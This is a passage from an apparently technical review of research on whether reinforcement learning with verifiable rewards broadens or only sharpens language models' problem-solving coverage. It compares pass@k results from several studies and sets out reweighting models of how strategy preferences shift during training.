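By step 450, test pass@256 had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, too many to attribute to chance. The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. Coverage fell even on the problems the model had trained on.

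Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during reinforcement learning raised pass@k slightly at large k, though the base model still scored higher. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. This is odd, because a model kept close to the base model should still solve the problems the base model can.

Yue and colleagues also found that each algorithm's pass@1 was 41 to 45 points below the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test. They take this as evidence that current algorithms make poor use of what the base model can already do. But the comparison assumes that the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling, which is the point in dispute.

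### Distillation as a contrast

Whether pass@k falls at large k depends on the kind of training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's written solutions, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k measured. A version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning did not keep such a lead throughout. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation adds reasoning patterns from the teacher model, while reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits.

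The distilled model is a useful positive control because it shows that the benchmark left room for improvement and that pass@k could detect it. It is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do in principle, because it learned from a far larger teacher and nobody matched the two kinds of training for data or computing power.

### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues allowed many more attempts, up to 8,192 on mathematics questions and 2,048 on most others (half as many for the largest models). They counted the questions that each trained model gained and lost relative to its base model. The percentages below, calculated from their counts, divide the losses by the questions the base model solved and the gains by those it didn't:

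| Trained model | Base model solved | Of these, lost | Base model never solved | Of these, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,563 | 163 (6.4%) | 841 | 36 (4.3%) |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,563 | 175 (6.8%) | 841 | 48 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,771 | 56 (2.0%) | 633 | 28 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,771 | 86 (3.1%) | 633 | 26 (4.1%) |
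| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,441 | 23 (0.9%) | 509 | 8 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,497 | 23 (0.9%) | 453 | 16 (3.5%) |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The difference could be due to chance for Phi-4, but it is too large to be chance for the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more precise without expanding what they can do.

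The counts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. When a base model already solves three quarters of the questions, there are three times as many to lose as to gain. The four larger models gained a higher share of the unsolved questions than they lost of the solved ones. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because most solved questions were never at risk and some unsolved ones may be impossible or have a wrong answer key. Still, the number of gains is small partly because the base models left few questions unsolved.

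On mathematics, the first ProRL model gained 5 questions and lost 56, and 48 of the losses were in the Minerva and OlympiadBench collections. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it gained 3 and lost 26. Losing a fact that turns up once in 2,048 attempts is weak evidence of worse reasoning, so the non-mathematical totals probably overstate the damage.

### ProRL and its puzzles

Liu, Diao and colleagues, who developed ProRL, reported in 2025 that prolonged training had expanded the range of problems their model could solve, mainly on tasks where the base model did badly. They modified GRPO to keep the model exploring over a long run, partly by resetting the reference copy of the model at intervals. Four of them also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues.

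Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies extracted answers from the models' output. ProRL had learned the expected answer formats by training on Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated puzzles, while the base model had not. When asked for the prime factors of 561, the base model might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17", which failed because the checker accepted only the right-hand side. It also put spaces between the letters of palindromes, so they failed the check that they read the same backwards. Wu and colleagues rewrote the extraction code to accept such answers, and say this explains why their Reasoning Gym results differ from the ones ProRL's developers reported.

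Some of the expansion remained after the correction. ProRL still led at moderate budgets on the dice puzzles described earlier, on one-dimensional pattern puzzles and on BoxNet, a planning task in which agents move coloured boxes to matching targets. It lost coverage on other puzzles, such as counting animals' legs and working out family relationships. The totals in the table above exclude all of these puzzles, including the tasks on which expansion was clearest.

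But such gains can be provisional. ProRL's lead on the dice puzzles disappeared once both models had 8,192 attempts.

### Problems with no success in 256 attempts

If training lets a model solve some new problems but makes it fail on a larger number that it could solve before, pass@k falls and hides the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 MATH problems, with 8 answers per problem, and gave each checkpoint 256 attempts at problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

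The base model solved 711 of these 976 problems and failed on the other 265. After two passes over the training data, the model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the original 711.

A problem with a tiny success rate can easily move from no successes to one without any change in the model, so the size of each change matters. The table shows the position at the end of training. For gained problems it counts correct answers by the trained model, and for lost problems correct answers by the base model:

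| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If the model's success rates hadn't changed, the two columns would be about equal, so the losses are real. The gains are harder to establish. Of the 70 problems gained after two passes, 43 had a single correct answer and only 3 had five or more. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate is unchanged and the two samples contain five correct answers in total, there is a 3.1% chance that all five are in the later sample. With hundreds of hard problems, a few such cases could still arise by luck. The best evidence of gains is that 4 of the 265 problems had at least seven correct answers at one or more of the six checkpoints. If the success rate were unchanged, the probability of this would be below 1% for each problem at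 a given checkpoint.

Answer format could also account for some of the gains. In the study's main results, any boxed answer in a response counts, and the base model solves about 766 of the same problems, 55 more than in the tracking experiment. A stricter rule in the tracking experiment would explain the difference, since some problems would count as unsolved only because the base model put its answer in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in short training runs to better instruction-following and answer placement.

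They attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of 8 attempts, its success rate is probably high enough to make pass@256 almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already favours. This fits the results between the fifth and twentieth passes, when average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

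Because the argument treats each problem separately, it goes too far in concluding that practice on solved problems can't expand what a model solves. The AIME, Minerva and OlympiadBench problems weren't in the training set, so any real gains on them must have come from practice on other problems.

### Whether to train on the hardest problems

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by updating the model only on problems where all 8 sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger when there were more successes.

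Standard GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so this experiment used the fixed rewards of +1 and −1 described earlier. For such groups, these rewards only make the model less likely to repeat its mistakes, which may have made its attempts more varied without teaching it anything about the problems. The base model could also already solve these problems given enough attempts. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts still has a 93% chance of getting eight attempts in a row wrong.

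Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives most weight to groups with no successes, progressively less to those with one, two or three, and none to the rest. The table gives pass@256 for the base model, for ordinary training with REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient algorithm) and for BBG:

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
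| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG avoids the losses and also improves pass@1, for example from 28.5% to 37.1% on OlympiadBench. These results are weak evidence of expansion, because BBG ties the base model on three of the benchmarks and its gain on AIME is three problems from a single training run.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* recommends nearly the opposite treatment. Its method trains normally on problems that the base model solves at least once in 8 attempts and keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the others. With Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, over three training seeds, this method also gave better coverage than GRPO at large k, along with better pass@1.

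The prediction concerns problems that the base model solves on about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The base model usually solves these within 256 attempts, but most training groups contain no correct answer. Training on other problems makes the model more confident overall, and the rare correct solution can become less likely before any reward reinforces it. As predicted, the coverage lost after GRPO was on these problems. The study sorted problems using one set of base-model samples and measured the base model's coverage with another, so the same lucky successes couldn't affect both.

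Both remedies beat ordinary training, although one concentrates on the problems that the other protects. Both limit ordinary sharpening on problems the model rarely solves, so their success suggests that the losses at large k come from a fixable feature of the training recipe. These results don't establish whether either method teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* gives a different explanation for why gains on hard problems go unnoticed. It attributes this to primacy bias, a model's tendency to rely on what it learned first. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones. Training only on hard problems does more to extend what the model can solve, but if it continues for long, the model starts to forget how to solve easy problems. On unfamiliar tasks, the model has little to forget,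 so pass@k rises. In mathematics and programming, which pretraining covered well, forgetting can outweigh the gains.

A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the idea. The researchers trained a network to recognise digits from a set in which some digits were much more common than others, then applied GRPO with a reward for correct answers. When the GRPO data contained mainly the rare digits, pass@k rose at first, then fell as the network got worse at the common ones. The analogy with reasoning is loose because there are only ten possible answers. Random guessing would give a pass@64 of 99.9%, so high coverage in this experiment mostly reflects varied guesses.

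The results from language models fit only part of this account. Of the 152 lost problems that Chen and colleagues found, 120 had fewer than five correct answers in the base model's 256 attempts, a success rate below 2%. The problems forgotten in ordinary training were therefore mostly hard ones, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* predicts. Forgetting easy problems may matter more when a model trains only on hard ones. Counting individual questions also reveals gains that losses could offset in an average, but when Wu and colleagues did this for mathematics, the two ProRL models had gained only 5 and 9 questions.

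### A trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at a time. In the first stage of training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call these two phases discovery and sharpening, and suggest that each side of the dispute has described one of them.

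The run differed from the smaller ones in its training method as well as its model size. The update rule was designed to amplify improbable tokens and had no lower limit on how far it could correct them. The training problems became harder partway through. The maximum response length started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, so this stage lasted at least 3,200 steps. By the end, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems and 84.2% of AIME 2026 problems on a single attempt.

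The discovery phase may have more mundane explanations. The base model rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step, and the reward included a point for using the required format. Some of the early rise in pass@1024 could therefore come from the model learning to write longer solutions and mark the final answer properly. Tang and colleagues say this phase "unlocks dormant pathways", which also fits the view that the base model already had the strategies.

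A model with 104 billion parameters, trained in the same way, reached 71.2% on AIME 2024 in the first stage, so the larger model ended up more accurate. But finding out whether a discovery phase needs a very large model would require comparing pass@1024 curves for the two sizes.

### One model, both directions

Cheng and colleagues found expansion and shrinkage in the same trained model. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 200 steps of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, about two passes over the data, and compared pass@1024:

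| Benchmark | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 34.0% | 51.0% |

One AIME result is a gain of two problems out of 30, and the other is a loss of two. Chance could easily produce both, so they aren't evidence for either side.

The change on BoxNet is much larger, and single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 3.8% to 9.9%. The training data contained only mathematics, so the model didn't practise on BoxNet puzzles as ProRL had. Format remains a possible explanation, because training on mathematics might make a model better at following formatting instructions. BoxNet answers have to be a list in a particular computer-readable notation, and Wu and colleagues needed several repairs to read their much smaller base model's answers fairly. Reading a few dozen of the base model's failed answers would probably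 show whether format explains the gain.

Other results from the same study make a general rule look unlikely. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, trained on the same mathematics problems, moved in the opposite direction to Qwen on AIME 2025. On BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1024 rose but its pass@1 fell, so it solved more of the puzzles but less reliably. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in its pass@1024 on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

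### What the differences in design explain

| Study | Base model | Training | Largest k | Change at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,000 problems, about 29 passes | 256 | 69.1% to 63.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | R1-distilled model, 1.5 billion (for ProRL v1) | Prolonged, including logic puzzles | 8,192 | 5 mathematics questions gained, 56 lost |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7,500 problems, 20 passes | 256 | 38 problems gained, 152 lost |
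| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 48,000 problems, about 2 passes | 1,024 | Down on AIME 2024, up on AIME 2025 and BoxNet |
| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5, 1 trillion | At least 3,200 steps, harder problems later | 1,024 | Rises, then levels off |

The base model's success rate explains much of the difference in these results. ProRL's base model already solved 28 of 30 AIME 2024 problems at k = 8,192, so training could add at most two and could lose as many as 28. BoxNet and the dice puzzles left much more room for improvement. But low coverage doesn't guarantee a gain. On one set of programming problems, ProRL's base model solved only 46.4% within 2,048 attempts, and the trained model solved 43.0%, gaining 10 problems and losing 21.

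The effect of training length is less clear because more steps can mean more problems or more repetition. Coverage declined most clearly in runs that went over the same few thousand problems 20 to 29 times. Ring-Zero trained for much longer, switching to harder problems along the way, and its coverage levelled off instead of falling. Repetition may therefore do more harm than length, but none of these studies varied one while holding the other fixed. Two studies of the same model could disagree because they tested it after different amounts of training. The GRPO run by Yue and colleagues showed almost no loss of coverage at step 150 but a clear loss at step 450.

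The choice of k affects which model looks better. Chen and colleagues found that GRPO's advantage over the base model disappeared between k = 4 and k = 8 on MATH-500, and between k = 8 and k = 16 on the harder AIME 2025. An apparent expansion at k = 1,024 can become a tie at k = 8,192, as it did on the dice puzzles. The BoxNet gain hasn't been tested at such a large k.

The effect of domain is harder to isolate. Expansion appears most clearly on artificial puzzles, which tend to be unfamiliar to the base model, to require unusual answer formats and, in ProRL's case, to resemble the training data. Any of these could produce the gain. The BoxNet result from Cheng and colleagues makes practice on the same puzzles a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliarity or answer format.

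The main comparisons by Yue, Wu, Chen and their colleagues all sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of these settings. Top-p truncation removes more alternatives from a model whose probabilities are already concentrated, so some of the "lost" problems might still be solvable without it. The temperature-matching test by Yue and colleagues suggests that decoding settings don't explain the whole gap, but none of the three studies repeated its question-by-question counts without truncation.

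## How reweighting alone can raise or lower pass@k

Reinforcement learning lowered pass@k at large k in some of these studies and raised it in others. A model with a fixed set of strategies can produce either result just by changing how often it uses each one, so a change in pass@k alone doesn't show that the model has lost or gained abilities.

### Training as a tilt

Suppose a model picks one strategy for each attempt, with the same probabilities whatever the problem. Call the probability of picking strategy j its weight, wⱼ. Strategy j solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ, which training doesn't change. The success rate on problem x is

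pₓ = Σ wⱼ qₓⱼ

Each strategy also has an average reward fⱼ, which is its success rate averaged over all the training problems. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, describes training for a time τ by the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(τ fⱼ)

followed by rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt. It multiplies the odds between two strategies by exp(τ × the difference in their average rewards). A strategy with a weight of zero stays at zero, and a strategy with a positive weight never quite reaches zero.

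The rule is exact for an idealised algorithm with unlimited samples. Liu reports that simulated GRPO stays very close to it, but the approximation uses a single success rate for all problems. Actual GRPO standardises rewards separately for each problem, which gives extra weight to successes on problems the model rarely solves.

### Better at one attempt, worse at 64

Suppose 80% of problems can be solved only with strategy A, and the other 20% only with strategy B. Each strategy works half the time on the problems it can solve, so A's average reward across all problems is 0.4 and B's is 0.1. The base model uses A in 70% of attempts and B in 30%.

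With τ = 12.5, the tilt multiplies A's weight by e⁵, about 148, and B's by e^1.25, about 3.5. After rescaling, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. The success rate rises from 35% to 49.5% on A's problems and falls from 15% to 0.5% on B's.

| k | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 85.5% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 94.5% |
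| 1,024 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The curves cross at four attempts, and at 64 the trained model is 14.5 points behind. It still has strategy B, which still works half the time on the problems it suits. With 1,024 attempts the trained model nearly catches up, so stopping at 64 could lead someone to conclude wrongly that training had destroyed an ability.

GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, which would slow B's decline here, but a rough calculation suggests it wouldn't stop it. The only right answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of at most 3.87. B's problems therefore push the model toward B by at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 3.87, or about 0.39, while A's problems push it toward A by about 0.8.

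### A rare strategy that spreads

Now suppose that only strategy C solves a set of unfamiliar puzzles, and that it always works on them. The base model uses C in 0.1% of attempts, so its pass@256 on the puzzles is 23%. If training raises C's share to 10%, pass@256 rises to nearly 100%.

Strategy C only has to do well on the training problems, which don't need to include the puzzles. For the same τ of 12.5, its average training reward must be about 0.38 higher than the average for the other strategies combined. A gain like the one on BoxNet after training on mathematics could therefore come from reweighting. With 10,000 attempts, the base model in this example would also solve almost every puzzle.

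### How preferences carry over to new problems

Real models choose different strategies for different problems. Cheng and colleagues allow for this by giving each problem a list of numerical features. The overlap between two problems measures how similar their features are, and it determines how much a change in strategy on a training problem carries over to a new one. If training on a single problem multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by 16 on that problem, it multiplies the odds on a new problem with an overlap of 0.5 by 16^0.5, which is 4. An overlap of zero leaves the odds on the new problem unchanged, and a negative overlap pushes them the other way.

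They then work out where training ends up when the penalty for leaving the base model is very weak. Each strategy's total is the sum of the new problem's overlaps with all the training problems on which that strategy is valid. On the new problem, the trained model uses only the strategies with the highest total, in the same proportions to one another as before training.

Reweighting can make a model stop solving a problem by removing the strategy it needs. Suppose a new geometry problem overlaps equally with three training problems. Algebra works on all three, and drawing an extra line works on two. After training, the model uses only algebra, so if the new problem needs the extra line, the model no longer solves it.

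Their coverage theorem turns this into a statement about pass@N, where N is the number of attempts. It assumes that a valid strategy always gives the right answer, so the only question is how often a model picks one. Choose a share α of the benchmark, with N larger than ln(4/α). Either of these results can follow:

- The base model leads by more than α/2 if training removes every valid strategy on at least a share α of the problems, and the base model's chance of picking a valid strategy is ln(4/α)/N or less on at most a share α/4.
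- The trained model leads by more than α/4 if the base model's chance of picking a valid strategy is 1/(4N) or less on at least a share α of the problems, and the trained model's chance is ln(4/α)/N or less on at most a share α/4.

For N = 256 attempts and α = 20%, ln(4/α)/N is about 1.2% and 1/(4N) is one in 1,024. Suppose the base model has more than a 1.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt for at least 95% of the problems. If training then removes all the valid strategies from 20% of the problems, the base model's pass@256 is more than 10 percentage points higher than the trained model's. Suppose instead that the base model's chance per attempt is at most one in 1,024 on 20% of the problems. If training raises the chance above 1.2% on at least 95% of all the problems, the trained model's pass@256 is more than 5 points higher than the base model's.

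The proof only needs bounds on how often each model fails. In the first case, the trained model fails on at least 20% of the problems. The base model fails on at most 5% of the problems because they are too hard for it, and on less than another 5% through bad luck. The second case works the same way with the models swapped, except that the base model solves a few of its hard problems by luck.

Both halves of the theorem use the same fixed list of strategies. Cheng and colleagues conclude that broader coverage in a sample need not mean new strategies. They didn't measure which strategies were valid on BoxNet or AIME, so the theorem is a possible but unconfirmed explanation of their results there.

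### When a gain has to cost something

The subtitle of Liu's paper is "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price". The example with A and B illustrates this. The success rate on one of A's problems plus the success rate on one of B's is always 50%, because the weights add up to 1, so neither can rise unless the other falls. Training raised the first from 35% to 49.5% and lowered the second from 15% to 0.5%.

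The general condition uses prices. Give each problem x a positive price yₓ, and suppose that every strategy earns the same total:

Σ yₓ qₓⱼ = μ, for every strategy j

Then the sum of the success rates, each times its problem's multiplier, is μ whatever the weights are, so any gain on one problem requires a loss on another. Liu also proves the converse, that if no such multipliers exist, some change in the weights raises at least one problem's success rate and lowers none.

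Prices always exist if each strategy is the only one that works on some of the problems. The other strategies may succeed there occasionally, as long as their success rates are low enough. But it isn't enough for each strategy to be the best on some problem. Liu gives a counterexample with three problems and three strategies. The last two columns show what a tilt does if the weights start at 40%, 30% and 30%, and strategy 3 rises to 80%:

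| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 65.0% | 90.0% |

Each strategy is the best on one problem, but strategy 3 is nearly as good as the other strategies on the problems where they are best. Moving weight to strategy 3 raises the success rate on all three problems, so the trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model at every k. The subtitle is therefore too strong, because a gain must come with a loss only when the strategies are specialised enough. Nobody has measured whether the strategies of real language models are that specialised.

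Even when there has to be a price, it can be very small at the budgets people use. Liu considers a training method that maximises pass@1 while keeping every problem's success rate above a chosen fraction of its original value. For strategies A and B, the results are:

| Fraction of each success rate kept | Weights of A and B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70%, 30% | 31.0% | 100.0% |
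| 50% | 85%, 15% | 35.5% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 94%, 6% | 38.2% | 97.2% |
| 10% | 97%, 3% | 39.1% | 92.4% |
| 0% | 100%, 0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Achieving half the possible gain in pass@1 lowers pass@64 by about a tenth of a point, while gaining the last 1.8 points of pass@1 lowers it by 17 points. This fits the earlier finding that training recipes that limit sharpening on rarely solved problems can improve pass@1 and still keep most of the coverage.

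### How many times the curves can cross

Let G(p) be the change, from before training to after, in the share of problems with a success rate of p or less. Liu proves that the two pass@k curves cross at most as many times as G changes sign. For A and B, G is positive between 0.5% and 15%, where training made problems harder, and negative between 35% and 49.5%, where it made them easier. G changes sign only once, so the curves cross only at four attempts.

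Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, proves the same bound. (Liu cites an earlier version, with a different title, as by Yang and Chen.) The bound follows from the definition of pass@k alone, so it would also hold if training had taught the model entirely new strategies.

Yang also gives conditions under which there can be only one crossing. The trained model's success rate on a problem must depend only on the base model's success rate, and there must be a single break-even level. Problems below that level get harder or stay the same, and problems above it get easier or stay the same, without any problem moving to the other side. (The reverse pattern also works.)

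Liu states a looser version, which requires only that training keep the problems in the same order of difficulty. That isn't enough. Suppose a benchmark has four equally common kinds of problem, and training changes their success rates from 50% to 60%, from 10% to 5%, from 1% to 2%, and from 0.1% to 0.05%. The order stays the same, but the curves cross three times:

| k | Before training | After training |
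|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| 10 | 43.9% | 39.7% |
| 100 | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 84.8% |

Liu assumes in the proof that there is only one break-even level, but does not state this condition in the theorem. Two crossings in a real comparison would therefore not refute the tilt model, even if training had preserved the order of difficulty.

Even one crossing is hard to establish, because pass@k values at neighbouring k come from the same samples. Yang requires a confidence band for the whole curve to show a lead at some small k and a deficit at a larger one. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on response length, only one passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing several models.

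According to Liu, a crossing must occur if every strategy able to solve the hardest problems has a below-average reward. B meets this condition. The tilt then makes the hardest problems even harder, and at large enough k those problems determine which model is ahead. When the condition fails, the outcome is less clear. Liu's main text reports no crossings in 400 simulated cases of this kind, but the appendix gives a rate of 15%.

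### Why the problems have to share strategies

If each problem had its own set of weights, idealised training could never lower a success rate, because it would move weight only towards strategies that work on that problem. The base model could then never overtake the trained one, so Liu concludes that a crossing requires problems to share strategies. The one exception, for which Liu cites *F-GRPO* (2026), is that a success rate can fall temporarily by chance when training uses finite groups of samples.

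Even with separate weights, a problem can lose one of its correct strategies while its success rate rises, as long as another correct strategy becomes common enough to more than make up for the loss. The number of correct strategies would then fall even though pass@k rose.

Sharing also explains why two equally hard problems can respond very differently to training. Suppose A solves one problem 15% of the time, B solves another 35% of the time, and neither solves the other's problem. With the base weights of 70% and 30%, both problems have a success rate of 10.5%. After the weights shift to 99% and 1%, the first problem's success rate rises to 14.9% and the second's falls to 0.35%.

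Yang found this kind of split in real models. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. This wasn't sampling noise, because both halves of ProRL's attempts showed the same difference (53 and 52 successes out of 64 on the first problem, and none on the second). In all 20 comparisons that Yang examined, the base model's success rate alone did not determine the trained model's.

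Other studies show directly that training on some problems can lower performance on others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that correct solutions to other problems became less likely during training. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), more training on one problem raised its score from 11 to 16 out of 16 but lowered the score on a related family of problems from 64 to 23 out of 64. These results fit a model with shared strategies but don't prove it, because all problems share the network's parameters and could interfere in other ways.

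### What the curves can't rule out

Liu's conclusion that "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows directly from the model's assumptions, which are a fixed list of strategies and a fixed success rate for each strategy on every problem. The theorems and examples show that reweighting is enough to produce the observed curves, but they can't show that it actually produced them.

In fact, a tilt can reproduce almost any pair of pass@k curves. (This argument follows from the model but isn't in either paper.) Suppose a problem's success rate is p before training and p′ afterwards. Invent a strategy that succeeds on every problem exactly as often as the trained model does, and give it a tiny weight δ in the base model. A second strategy makes up the rest, so its success rate has to be

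(p − δp′) / (1 − δ)

This is a possible success rate whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1 and δ is small enough. For a problem that goes from one success in 1,000 to 80%, δ can be as large as one in 800. If training raised pass@1, the invented strategy has the higher average reward, so the tilt moves nearly all the weight to it. Two fixed strategies can therefore match both curves as closely as we like, even if the real model learned something new. Pass@k results alone can't rule out reweighting, so evidence against it has to come from the solutions.

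Reweighting alone can't raise a model's success rate on a problem above that of its best old strategy, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. If each of the base model's strategies solves a problem at most 5% of the time, and the trained model solves it 60% of the time, reweighting alone can't explain the gain. *Select and Improve* found something close to this in its model that could only reason backward, and the results of Qin and colleagues also point to better execution. Both are evidence against the assumption that each strategy's success rate stays fixed during training, though neither shows a new strategy.

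The main evidence for fixed success rates comes from *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* by Chen, Li and Zou (2025), who analysed an earlier version of the tilt. They gave a trained model partial solutions that followed a particular pattern and measured how often it finished correctly. On simple number puzzles, each pattern's success rate barely changed with training. But across all their tasks, they say only that the rates "sometimes" stayed about the same.

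Yang ran a similar test on nine problems that ProRL had stopped solving, starting it on a correct solution by the base model. Given the first 512 tokens, ProRL succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, and given the first 4,096, in only 17.2%. These rates should have been much higher if ProRL had merely stopped choosing the right strategy. Some responses reached the key step, then expressed doubt about it and returned to ProRL's usual wrong answer. Training had apparently changed how ProRL continues a solution as well as how it begins one, which doesn't fit a model that picks a strategy once and then carries it out as well as before.

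Cheng and colleagues let execution improve with training, so these results don't count against their version. They still assume a fixed list of strategies, and a strategy that became common even though training was very unlikely to sample it would be evidence against that assumption. With unlimited samples, a tilt can raise the weight of any strategy that starts above zero, even at one in a billion, but a real run would almost certainly never sample a strategy that rare. If it became common anyway, the model must have built it from more common parts or carried it over from something else it had learned. It is hard to prove, though, that the strategy was so rare before training.

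## Experiments in which the base model's knowledge is controlled

Nobody knows everything in an ordinary base model's pretraining data, so a strategy first seen after reinforcement learning may have been learned in pretraining. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on synthetic data, or by inventing tasks that no pretraining corpus contains. They can then ask whether a gain comes from a new elementary strategy, a new combination of old steps, or better execution of something the model could already do.

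### Models that never succeed

GRPO can't take a model beyond what pretraining gave it, according to Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* They begin with a theoretical optimum. Suppose the base model answers a problem correctly with probability Q, and training maximises the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best possible model then answers correctly with probability

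Qa / (1 − Q + Qa), where a = e^(1/β)

This is the same exponential tilt, applied to right and wrong answers instead of strategies. For small Q, the improvement is at most (a − 1)Q, and Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO can only scale up a tiny probability by a constant factor. But *Select and Improve* used β = 0.05, which makes a about 485 million, so a success rate of one in a billion would become 33%. In practice, the number of answers a run samples limits the gain, and the formula leaves that out.

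Their experiments are more informative. They trained transformers with 45 million parameters from scratch on 67 million short examples, each with a string of characters and a list of operations to apply to it. One operation, traversal, replaces every character according to a fixed table. The other, shift, moves the first character to the end. After some supervised fine-tuning, they applied GRPO and tested four kinds of unfamiliar problem:

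| Test | Pretraining covered | The test required | Accuracy without prior exposure, even after GRPO | Largest gain once pretraining included some examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | One or two traversals | Three traversals | 0% | 39 points |
| Length | Five or six characters | Seven characters | 0% | 21 points |
| Symbols | One alphabet | The same task in another alphabet | 0% | 30 points |
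| Composition | Two traversals, or two shifts | One of each | 0% | 10 points |

Most of the accuracy on the composition test came from pretraining. When only 2.5% of the pretraining examples mixed the two operations, accuracy was 75% before GRPO.

The zeros are partly due to the algorithm, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. One result goes against the general conclusion. When pretraining covered two and three traversals but never one, GRPO on single-traversal problems raised accuracy on them from 0% to 6%. The model could already perform a traversal but had to learn to stop after one.

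### Partial rewards

A more generous reward can raise a model's success rate above zero. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduce DELTA, a benchmark that includes puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots that carry coloured tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on that colour, or add a colour at the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

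Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed helped for about 100 steps, but then progress stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can earn partial credit without the right idea, because one that rejects every tape passes all the tests where rejection is correct.

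The partial reward was useful as a warm-up. After Sun and colleagues switched the partly trained model to the all-or-nothing reward, for about 450 steps fewer than 1% of its programs passed. Then the rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole test set. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress.

The rarity of successes can explain the flat phase. Each step sampled 768 programs, so at a success rate of one in 10,000, a complete solution would turn up about once in 13 steps. Each success makes the next one a little more likely, so progress speeds up. Reweighting a rare solution would produce the same curve, so the sudden rise alone isn't evidence that the model discovered a new strategy.

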